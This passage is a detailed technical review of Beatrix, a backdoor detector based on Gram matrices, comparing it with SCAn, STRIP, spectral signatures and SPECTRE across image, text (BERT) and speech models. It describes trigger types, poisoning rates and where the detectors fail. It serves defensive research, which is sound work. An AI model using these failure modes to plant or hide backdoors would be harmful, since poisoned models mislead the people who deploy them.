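Ma and colleagues used orders 1 to 9 in their first experiments, including the tests of the clean set. They then measured how the false alarm rate changed with P, with the detection rate fixed at 95% or 99.5%. The false alarm rate was stable from P = 4 onwards, so they used four orders in the remaining experiments. In their presentation of the work, they describe the third or fourth order as sufficient.

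The rate probably settles because high orders produce nearly the same entries. On a 4 × 4 feature map with non-negative activations, an order-1 entry can be up to 8 times the corresponding order-4 entry, but an order-4 entry can be at most 1.47 times the order-9 entry.

Ma and colleagues contrast this with the OOD detector, which they say needs orders up to 10, especially when the two datasets look similar. Sastry and Oore's results for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 suggest the opposite.

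The time per input rose from 8.9 microseconds at P = 1 to 78.5 at P = 9, or about 8.7 microseconds for each extra order. At P = 4 it was 35.1 microseconds, averaged over 1,000 traffic-sign images on one graphics card. These times probably exclude the network's own computation, which the prediction requires anyway.

Other run-time defences were much slower in the same comparison:

| Method | Time per input | Main reason |
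|---|---|---|
| Beatrix, P = 4 | 0.000035 s | compares Gram entries with stored ranges |
| STRIP | 0.04 s | blends the input with other images and classifies each blend |
| SentiNet | 0.11 s | cuts out an influential region and pastes it on other images |
| SCAn | 13.58 s | updates its two-group model for every input |

Beatrix computes its ranges once per model, before scoring any inputs. At four bytes per number, the limits for 512 channels, four orders and ten classes take about 42 megabytes, and nine orders would take about 95. The number of channels affects storage more than the number of orders does, because doubling the channels roughly quadruples the number of entries.

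### Finding the infected class

The first stage flags some clean inputs in every class, so a few flagged inputs do not show that a class is infected. The second stage therefore compares the flagged and unflagged inputs within each predicted class. If a class is infected, its flagged inputs should be mostly triggered images, and their features should differ clearly from those of the unflagged inputs.

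Ma and colleagues measure this difference with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two sets of feature vectors without assuming that they are Gaussian. It uses a kernel, a function that gives the similarity of two vectors. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel

similarity of x and y = exp(−β × squared distance between x and y)

where β is a positive constant. The similarity is 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 as they move apart. If A and B are the average similarities within the two groups and C is the average similarity between them, then

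MMD² = A + B − 2C

Suppose the average similarity is A = 0.8 within the first group, B = 0.7 within the second, and C = 0.3 between the two. Then MMD² = A + B − 2C = 0.8 + 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.9. If both groups come from the same distribution, the three averages are about equal and MMD² is close to zero. With a Gaussian kernel, MMD² responds to differences in every moment, whereas using the dot product as the similarity would compare only the groups' means. The Gaussian kernel is therefore useful against sample-specific triggers, which leave the means close together.

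The regularised version (RMMD) subtracts a share of each group's internal similarity:

RMMD = MMD² − λ₁A − λ₂B

With both constants set to 0.1, the example gives 0.9 − 0.08 − 0.07 = 0.75. Ma and colleagues chose this version because it works better when the groups are small and unequal in size. That is usual here, since most inputs to a deployed model are clean.

Beatrix then compares the classes with each other. For each class it computes an anomaly index:

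index = |RMMD − median RMMD| / (1.4826 × MAD of the RMMDs)

The median and MAD are taken over all classes, and the factor 1.4826 converts a MAD into a standard deviation for normally distributed values. Beatrix flags a class if its index is at least e² (about 7.4).

Suppose ten classes have RMMDs of 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.12, 0.13, 0.13, 0.14, 0.15, 0.16 and 0.60. The median is 0.13 and the MAD is 0.015, which becomes 0.0222 when multiplied by the usual constant of 1.4826. The last class has an index of 0.47 / 0.0222 = 21, so Beatrix flags it. The class with an RMMD of 0.16 has an index of only 1.3.

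Comparing classes also avoids a source of false positives that arises when a standard significance test is applied to each class separately. The first stage puts the most unusual inputs in the flagged group, so the two groups differ even in a clean class. This selection affects every class, so it also raises the median that an infected class has to stand out from.

Ma and colleagues attach a confidence of at least 1 − 10⁻⁹ to the e² cutoff, but this relies on RMMD being approximately normally distributed. Their own results show many more false alarms. The counts below follow from the published precision and recall for the sample-specific backdoor, and include two ablations:

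| Version | Traffic signs: infected classes found (of 43) | Clean classes flagged (of 1,806) | CIFAR-10: infected classes found (of 10) | Clean classes flagged (of 90) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beatrix | 41 | 6 | 10 | 2 |
| Mean and variance instead of MAD | 42 | 12 | 5 | 1 |
| Mahalanobis distance instead of RMMD | 33 | 12 | 1 | 2 |

Beatrix flagged 0.3% of the clean traffic-sign classes and 2.2% of the clean CIFAR-10 classes. The higher rate on CIFAR-10 may be partly due to its small number of classes, since a median and MAD computed from ten values are imprecise. The cutoff is therefore best treated as a rule of thumb.

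Replacing the second stage's kernel test with the Mahalanobis distance, with the first stage unchanged, reduced detection to only one of the ten infected CIFAR-10 classes. Using the mean and variance in the first stage also reduced detection on CIFAR-10, to half of the infected classes. On traffic signs, the same change found one more infected class but doubled the false alarms.

The anomaly index fails if the attacker infects most classes, because the median then comes from infected classes. In an all-to-all attack, the trigger makes the network assign each image to the class after its true one, so every class is infected. Ma and colleagues found that most RMMDs in such models were much larger than those of clean classes in models with a single infected class. They propose using the RMMD itself instead of the index in this case, and report the same pattern for an attack with eight triggers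 leading to different classes. A defender would need a reference value from comparable models, because the suspect model may have no clean classes.

BackdoorBench's implementation of Beatrix documents only the first stage, which ends by computing detection and false alarm rates for individual inputs. Its results therefore do not measure how well Beatrix finds infected classes.

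## Backdoor detection results against the baselines

In their own tests, Ma and colleagues found that Beatrix was far better than earlier defences at detecting sample-specific triggers, and about as good as the best of those defences at finding classes infected through universal triggers. In one independent comparison, Beatrix outperformed spectral signatures on average, but in another it did far worse than SCAn, even on sample-specific triggers.

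### Finding the infected class

Ma and colleagues trained backdoored networks on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes. For sample-specific triggers, they trained one network per target class, 43 for traffic signs and 10 for CIFAR-10. For universal triggers, they used four different patterns per target class, which gave 172 and 40 networks. The table shows F1 scores for detecting the infections:

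| Method | Traffic signs, sample-specific | Traffic signs, universal | CIFAR-10, sample-specific | CIFAR-10, universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beatrix | 91.1 | 96.8 | 90.9 | 92.7 |
| SCAn | 36.9 | 96.2 | 47.1 | 91.4 |
| Activation clustering | 11.1 | 92.5 | 42.1 | 79.1 |
| Neural Cleanse | 12.4 | 75.4 | 30.8 | 66.7 |
| ABS (whole models) | 32.7 | 87.7 | 42.3 | 63.2 |
| MNTD (whole models) | 69.4 | 85.8 | 60.4 | 77.3 |

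Beatrix and SCAn perform about equally on universal triggers. The published recall and precision imply that, on traffic signs, Beatrix found 168 of 172 infected classes and flagged 7 clean ones, while SCAn found 165 and flagged 6. Of the 40 infected classes on CIFAR-10, Beatrix found one more than SCAn. In an earlier and larger test in *Demon in the Variant*, with 1,376 traffic-sign networks and 320 CIFAR-10 networks, SCAn, activation clustering and Neural Cleanse all had high detection rates and negligible false alarms on universal triggers.

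Beatrix's advantage in finding infected classes is therefore almost entirely limited to sample-specific triggers. On traffic signs, Beatrix found 41 of the 43 infected classes and flagged 6 clean ones, while SCAn found 19 and flagged 41 clean ones. Activation clustering found 32 infected classes, more than SCAn, but it flagged about 500 clean ones, which is the main reason its F1 was only 11.1%. The CIFAR-10 scores are less certain because there are only ten infected classes, so each one changes recall by ten points.

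Ma and colleagues repeated the comparison on ImageNet images with an invisible sample-specific trigger, using 20 infected networks. Beatrix found 17 of the 20 infected classes with no false alarms. Activation clustering found 18 but also flagged 33 clean classes, while SCAn found 8 and flagged 3 clean classes.

The abstract of the Beatrix paper compares its F1 score of 91.1% on traffic signs with 36.9% for the state of the art, which is SCAn's score. MNTD scored 69.4% on traffic signs, but its F1 is hard to compare with the others because it classifies a whole model without identifying the infected class. It does this with a classifier trained on thousands of other models. Ma and colleagues tested MNTD on 100 clean and 100 infected models, whereas the class-level tests had 42 clean classes for every infected one. MNTD detected 55.8% of infected models and flagged about 5% of clean ones. At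 the same rates, 42 clean cases per infected case would give an F1 of roughly 30%. So 36.9% is the best competing score for identifying the infected class, but not for detecting that a model has a backdoor.

### Flagging single inputs

For the run-time test by Ma and colleagues, the table gives the share of triggered images caught, followed by the false alarm rate, which follows from the published precision and recall because half of the test images were clean:

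| Method | Traffic signs, sample-specific | Traffic signs, universal | CIFAR-10, sample-specific | CIFAR-10, universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beatrix | 99.8 / 0.2 | 99.8 / 3.7 | 99.0 / 4.8 | 97.2 / 2.9 |
| SCAn | 83.3 / 38 | 88.0 / 4.5 | 28.6 / 45 | 91.0 / 3.6 |
| STRIP | 23.0 / 32 | 86.7 / 1.9 | 20.9 / 27 | 87.8 / 3.6 |
| SentiNet | 0 / unknown | 91.5 / 3.6 | 0 / unknown | 90.3 / 2.9 |

Here Beatrix also has a modest lead on universal triggers. Its detection rate was 8 percentage points higher than the next best method's on traffic signs and 6 points higher on CIFAR-10, at similar false alarm rates.

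STRIP and SentiNet fail on sample-specific triggers because both combine the input with other images, and such a trigger loses its effect when the image around it changes.

SCAn failed in a stranger way. On CIFAR-10 it flagged 45% of clean images and only 29% of triggered ones, which is worse than flagging images at random. With universal triggers, its false alarm rate was below 5%. A lack of information about the trigger would explain why SCAn missed triggered images, but not why it flagged nearly half of the clean ones. Ma and colleagues, who ran their own reimplementation of SCAn, attribute the failure to its Gaussian model. Comparing the detectors at the same false alarm rate would have shown whether the problem was SCAn's threshold or its score.

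The ranking was similar for the invisible trigger on ImageNet. Beatrix caught 98.5% of triggered images with about 1% false alarms, while SCAn caught 45.8% with about 12%.

### Other triggers, text and speech

Ma and colleagues also ran Beatrix on several other attacks, without baselines:

| Backdoor | Data | Caught at 5% false alarms | Caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflections, as if seen through glass | traffic signs | 99.99 | 98.5 |
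| Poisoned image encoder, ImageNet | traffic signs | not given | 99.8 |
| Poisoned image encoder, CLIP | traffic signs | not given | 100 |
| Two ordinary objects appearing together | CIFAR-10 | 92.1 | not given |
| Slight warping of the image | CIFAR-10 | 89.9 | not given |
| Look-alike characters | online comments | 89.8 | not given |
| Added sentence | online comments | 75.2 | not given |
| Short burst of noise | spoken words | 77.5 | not given |

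The encoders are networks that turn images into general-purpose features, which other people use to build classifiers. A backdoor in the encoder carries over to those classifiers. Ma and colleagues scored the encoders' feature vectors directly, without a classifier. If these vectors have one number per channel, as is usual, and no negative values, order 1 alone would have produced the near-perfect results on encoders.

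The text experiments used BERT, a transformer language model, to classify comments as toxic or harmless. They covered only the detection of single inputs, because the second stage needs several classes to compare and this model has two. Beatrix missed about a tenth of the comments with look-alike characters and a quarter of those with an added sentence. A language model writes the added sentence for each comment, so this trigger is fluent, differs from input to input and contains no odd characters. The speech model recognises ten spoken words. Beatrix missed more than a fifth of the recordings with a trigger, but it identified the infected word.

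These results show that the method works outside images, but less well. They do not show how it compares with simpler detectors on text or speech. It is also unclear what the orders contribute there, because Ma and colleagues do not explain how they formed feature maps for the two models.

In their own test of an informed attacker, someone who controls the network's training can sharply reduce detection, but this also lowers the model's accuracy.

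### What the gap between Beatrix and SCAn measures

Beatrix and SCAn differ in three ways, so the 54-point gap between them on traffic signs can't be attributed to higher-order statistics alone. Beatrix uses Gram entries, a separate median-based range for each entry, and a kernel test. SCAn uses the features themselves, a shared covariance matrix, and a test that assumes Gaussian groups.

Ma and colleagues isolated the effect of Beatrix's kernel test by replacing only that test with a Mahalanobis distance. F1 for finding infected classes fell from 91.1% to 75.0% on traffic signs and from 90.9% to 15.4% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 score is far below SCAn's 47.1%, so Gram features alone cannot explain Beatrix's advantage there. On traffic signs, the altered version still scored twice as high as SCAn, which suggests that the first stage contributed a lot. That stage also includes the median-based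 ranges, so its contribution cannot be attributed to the Gram entries alone.

For a CIFAR-10 network with a sample-specific backdoor, Ma and colleagues also plotted the images of the target class along their two main directions of variation. Clean and triggered images overlapped in the plot of ordinary features but separated in the plot of Gram entries. However, images that overlap in two directions may still separate in another. The Gram entries also included order 1, so the plot does not show whether higher orders were necessary.

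A better experiment would keep the median-based ranges and the kernel test, and compare channel averages, order-1 Gram entries, and Gram entries from all four orders. The experiment that varied the number of orders comes closest, but it measured only false alarms on single inputs and had no version without a Gram matrix.

The original comparison also leaves out some of the most relevant baselines. Neither the main results nor the ImageNet comparison includes spectral signatures, SPECTRE, or the Mahalanobis detector for OOD inputs, although the paper mentions the first two in its discussion of earlier work. Other researchers have compared Beatrix directly with spectral signatures and SPECTRE, but on a different task.

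### Filtering a poisoned training set

Pan, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *ASSET*, tested whether detectors can find the poisoned images in a training set, so that the owner can remove them and train a clean network. They used a ResNet with CIFAR-10 and gave each detector that needs trusted data the same 1,000 clean images, or about 100 per class. The table shows the percentage of poisoned images that three of the detectors caught:

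| Attack and poisoned share of the training set | Beatrix | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible patch, 5% | 93.8 | 95.6 | 96.9 |
| Faint blended pattern, 5% | 67.9 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| Slight warping, 10% | 82.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Invisible sample-specific noise, 1% | 73.4 | 0.0 | 80.2 |
| Label-consistent, 1% | 91.2 | 80.2 | 99.8 |
| Sleeper Agent, 1% | 69.8 | 87.6 | 99.4 |
| Narcissus, 0.05% | 12.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

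In the last three attacks, the poisoned images have labels that look correct to a person.

Pan and colleagues report that, on average, Beatrix caught 70.4% of the poisoned images, SPECTRE 68.2%, spectral signatures 51.9% and activation clustering 48.9%. Beatrix also had the lowest average false alarm rate, at 1.5%. It leads SPECTRE only because of the warping attack. If that attack were excluded, SPECTRE would average 79% and Beatrix 68%. SPECTRE also did slightly better on the invisible sample-specific trigger, using only the mean and covariance of ordinary features, which is a counterexample to the claim that second-order methods cannot handle sample-specific triggers.

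The published rates imply that spectral signatures received the true number of poisoned images, which a real defender would not know. The rates for the visible patch work out to 3,750 images removed, exactly 1.5 times the 2,500 that were poisoned, and the same ratio holds for the warping attack. Even with this advantage, the method failed completely on three attacks.

The detection rate is a poor guide to whether the filtered data are safe. In *ASSET*, Pan and colleagues removed the images that Beatrix flagged, trained new networks on the rest, and measured how often the trigger still worked. For the warping attack, about 890 poisoned images remained, but the trigger worked only 2% of the time. For the visible patch, 155 remained and the trigger worked 56% of the time. For the blended pattern, 803 remained and it worked 95% of the time, about as often as with no defence. Over all seven attacks,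 the average success rate was 94% without a defence, 52% after spectral signatures and 39% after Beatrix. Their own method, which trains a network to give clean and poisoned images different losses, reduced it to 3%.

The weak result on the blended pattern may be unrepresentative. When Pan and colleagues varied the amount of poison, Beatrix left 803 of 2,500 poisoned images (32%) in the training set in one run, but only 31 of 10,000 (0.3%) in another. Its threshold is probably unstable, or its performance depends heavily on how the particular network trained.

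They also tested two settings in which the network does not learn from labelled images alone:

- **Transfer learning.** The owner starts with a network that someone else has trained and adapts it to a small dataset. Over four attacks, Beatrix caught 58.5% of the poisoned images, compared with 70.4% for SPECTRE and 46.7% for spectral signatures. All three had false alarm rates above 10%. Pan and colleagues found that clean and poisoned images overlap more in the features of such networks.
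- **Self-supervised learning.** The network learns features from unlabelled images, so a detector cannot compare images class by class and has to treat them all as one group. Against the one attack that worked well in this setting, Beatrix still caught 73.4% of poisoned images, while spectral signatures caught 1.2% and SPECTRE 0.4%. Removing the flagged images cut the trigger's success rate from 81% to 17%.

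The self-supervised result is some of the best independent evidence for Beatrix, since the two covariance-based methods found almost nothing in the same data. It does not show whether Beatrix did better because of the Gram entries or the median-based ranges.

### A comparison that reverses the ranking

*Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) introduces AGPD, a detector that uses gradients of the activations, and compares it with Beatrix, SCAn, spectral signatures and others. The task is again to filter a training set. The attack settings follow BackdoorBench, a public benchmark that, according to *BackdoorBench* (2024), covers 20 attacks and 32 defences in 11,492 pairings. Each detector had 10 clean images per class. The table shows the average share of poisoned images caught, followed by the false alarm rate:

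| Method | CIFAR-10, 12 attacks | Tiny ImageNet, 8 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Beatrix | 23.9 / 8.6 | 27.2 / 9.9 |
| SCAn | 72.8 / 0.6 | 79.1 / 0.0 |
| Spectral signatures | 10.7 / 2.6 | 13.2 / 0.3 |
| Activation clustering | 6.6 / 1.9 | 3.6 / 0.9 |
| AGPD | 96.7 / 0.2 | 99.9 / 0.1 |

The corresponding F1 scores on CIFAR-10 are 19.5% for Beatrix and 73.2% for SCAn. SCAn detected at least 87% of the poisoned images in nine of the twelve CIFAR-10 tests and none in the other three.

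The low scores for spectral signatures come partly from the settings, so they are not a fair baseline for Beatrix. For most of the CIFAR-10 attacks with a single target class, the published rates imply that the method flagged about 1,425 images, or 15% of the 9,500 with the target label. Since 5,000 images were poisoned, it could not have caught more than 28.5% of them. On Tiny ImageNet, the same rule limited it to about 16%. This explains why it caught 17% of images with a visible patch here but 96% in the tests by Pan and colleagues, who allowed it to remove more images than the attacker had poisoned.

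The simpler methods were also faster. Filtering CIFAR-10 took 8.9 minutes with Beatrix, 1.7 with spectral signatures and 1.3 with SCAn. Beatrix therefore took about 11 milliseconds per image, roughly 300 times the 35 microseconds that Ma and colleagues report. The longer figure may include running the network and computing the ranges, which the shorter one probably leaves out. SCAn was the slowest method in the run-time tests, but it is fast here because it fits its model only once for the whole dataset.

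### Why the evaluations disagree

Several attacks appear in more than one of the evaluations. For the three with the largest disagreements, the table shows the share of triggered or poisoned images that Beatrix caught, followed by the false alarm rate:

| Attack | Ma and colleagues, run time | Pan and colleagues, training set | AGPD comparison, training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight warping | 89.9 / 5 | 82.2 / 0.5 | 0.9 / 9.7 |
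| Invisible sample-specific noise | 98.5 / 1 (ImageNet) | 73.4 / 1.3 | 10.3 / 8.5 |
| Input-aware sample-specific trigger | 99.0 / 4.8 | not tested | 0.4 / 10.9 |

All figures are for CIFAR-10 except the one for ImageNet. The last row is the hardest to explain. One team found that Beatrix caught 99% of triggered images, and the other found that it caught almost none. Yet both used the same kind of attack, dataset and 18-layer architecture, both poisoned about 10% of the training images, and both had a trigger that worked almost every time.

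The original tests used 30 clean images per class and the AGPD comparison used 10, which could account for the higher false alarm rates. If the threshold for a class is the highest of 10 clean scores, the expected false alarm rate is 1/11, or 9.1%, close to the averages of 8.6% and 9.9%. The smaller number of clean images does not explain the missed triggers, because a threshold that flags 11% of clean images is not too high. Flagging images at random at that rate would also have caught 11% of the triggered ones. Unless the false alarms were mostly in other classes, the triggered images must have had lower deviation scores than ordinary clean images.

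One possible cause is that Beatrix is barely sensitive to unusually weak activity. If the trigger in these networks reduced activity in the chosen layer, the triggered images would look exceptionally normal. The choice of layer or an implementation fault, such as dividing by a negative limit, could also matter.

The differences between datasets also seem to come more from the setup than from the triggers. In the AGPD comparison, Beatrix caught 87% of images with a visible patch on CIFAR-10 and 1% on Tiny ImageNet. For the input-aware trigger, it caught 0.4% on CIFAR-10 and 65% on Tiny ImageNet. If Gram matrices were simply better or worse at detecting sample-specific triggers, the same attack should be easier to detect on both datasets. Running the original code on the same trained networks would show whether the implementation is responsible.

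SCAn's much better performance is easier to explain, because its test statistic depends on the class size and the share of the class that is poisoned. In the CIFAR-10 training sets, about 5,000 of the 9,500 images with the target label were poisoned. For the same distance between the group means, this makes the statistic about 50 times as large as it would be for 1,000 images of which 50 are poisoned. Even a small difference in means is then easy to detect, so SCAn can catch 99% of the input-aware triggers that defeated it in the original run-time test.

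The same dependence makes SCAn fail when poison is rare. With 0.5% of the training set poisoned, its detection rate in the AGPD comparison was close to zero. With 1%, it identified the target class in fewer than a fifth of the networks tested. An attack can succeed with that little poison, so SCAn is not a safe general choice despite its high average on heavily poisoned data.

Activation clustering has the opposite problem. It treats the smaller cluster in a class as the poisoned one, so it flags the clean images when more than half of the class is poisoned. In another test, the attacker spread the poison over five target classes, so poisoned images were a minority in each. Activation clustering then reached an average F1 of 91.1%, compared with 17.5% for Beatrix, 16.2% for spectral signatures and 0% for SCAn. The ranking of these detectors therefore depends on how much of each class the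 attacker has poisoned, as well as on the type of trigger.

### Large layers and detectors that use several layers

*Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis* (2023) reports that Beatrix failed in experiments with more than about 9,000 features. Memory may be the cause. A layer with 9,000 channels has about 40.5 million distinct Gram entries per order, so four orders take roughly 650 megabytes for one image at four bytes per entry. Thirty clean images of a single class would need more than 19 gigabytes. Using row sums instead of the full matrices would avoid this memory problem, but their effect on backdoor detection is unknown.

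More recent run-time detectors follow an input through several layers, which avoids having to choose a single layer. *TED++* (2025) tracks how an input's position relative to clean images of its predicted class changes from layer to layer, on the assumption that triggered inputs take a different path. It uses only 5 clean samples per class, compared with Beatrix's standard 30. In its own evaluation, *TED++* matched the IBD-PSC detector and outperformed the other run-time defences tested, though its computing time may limit its use.
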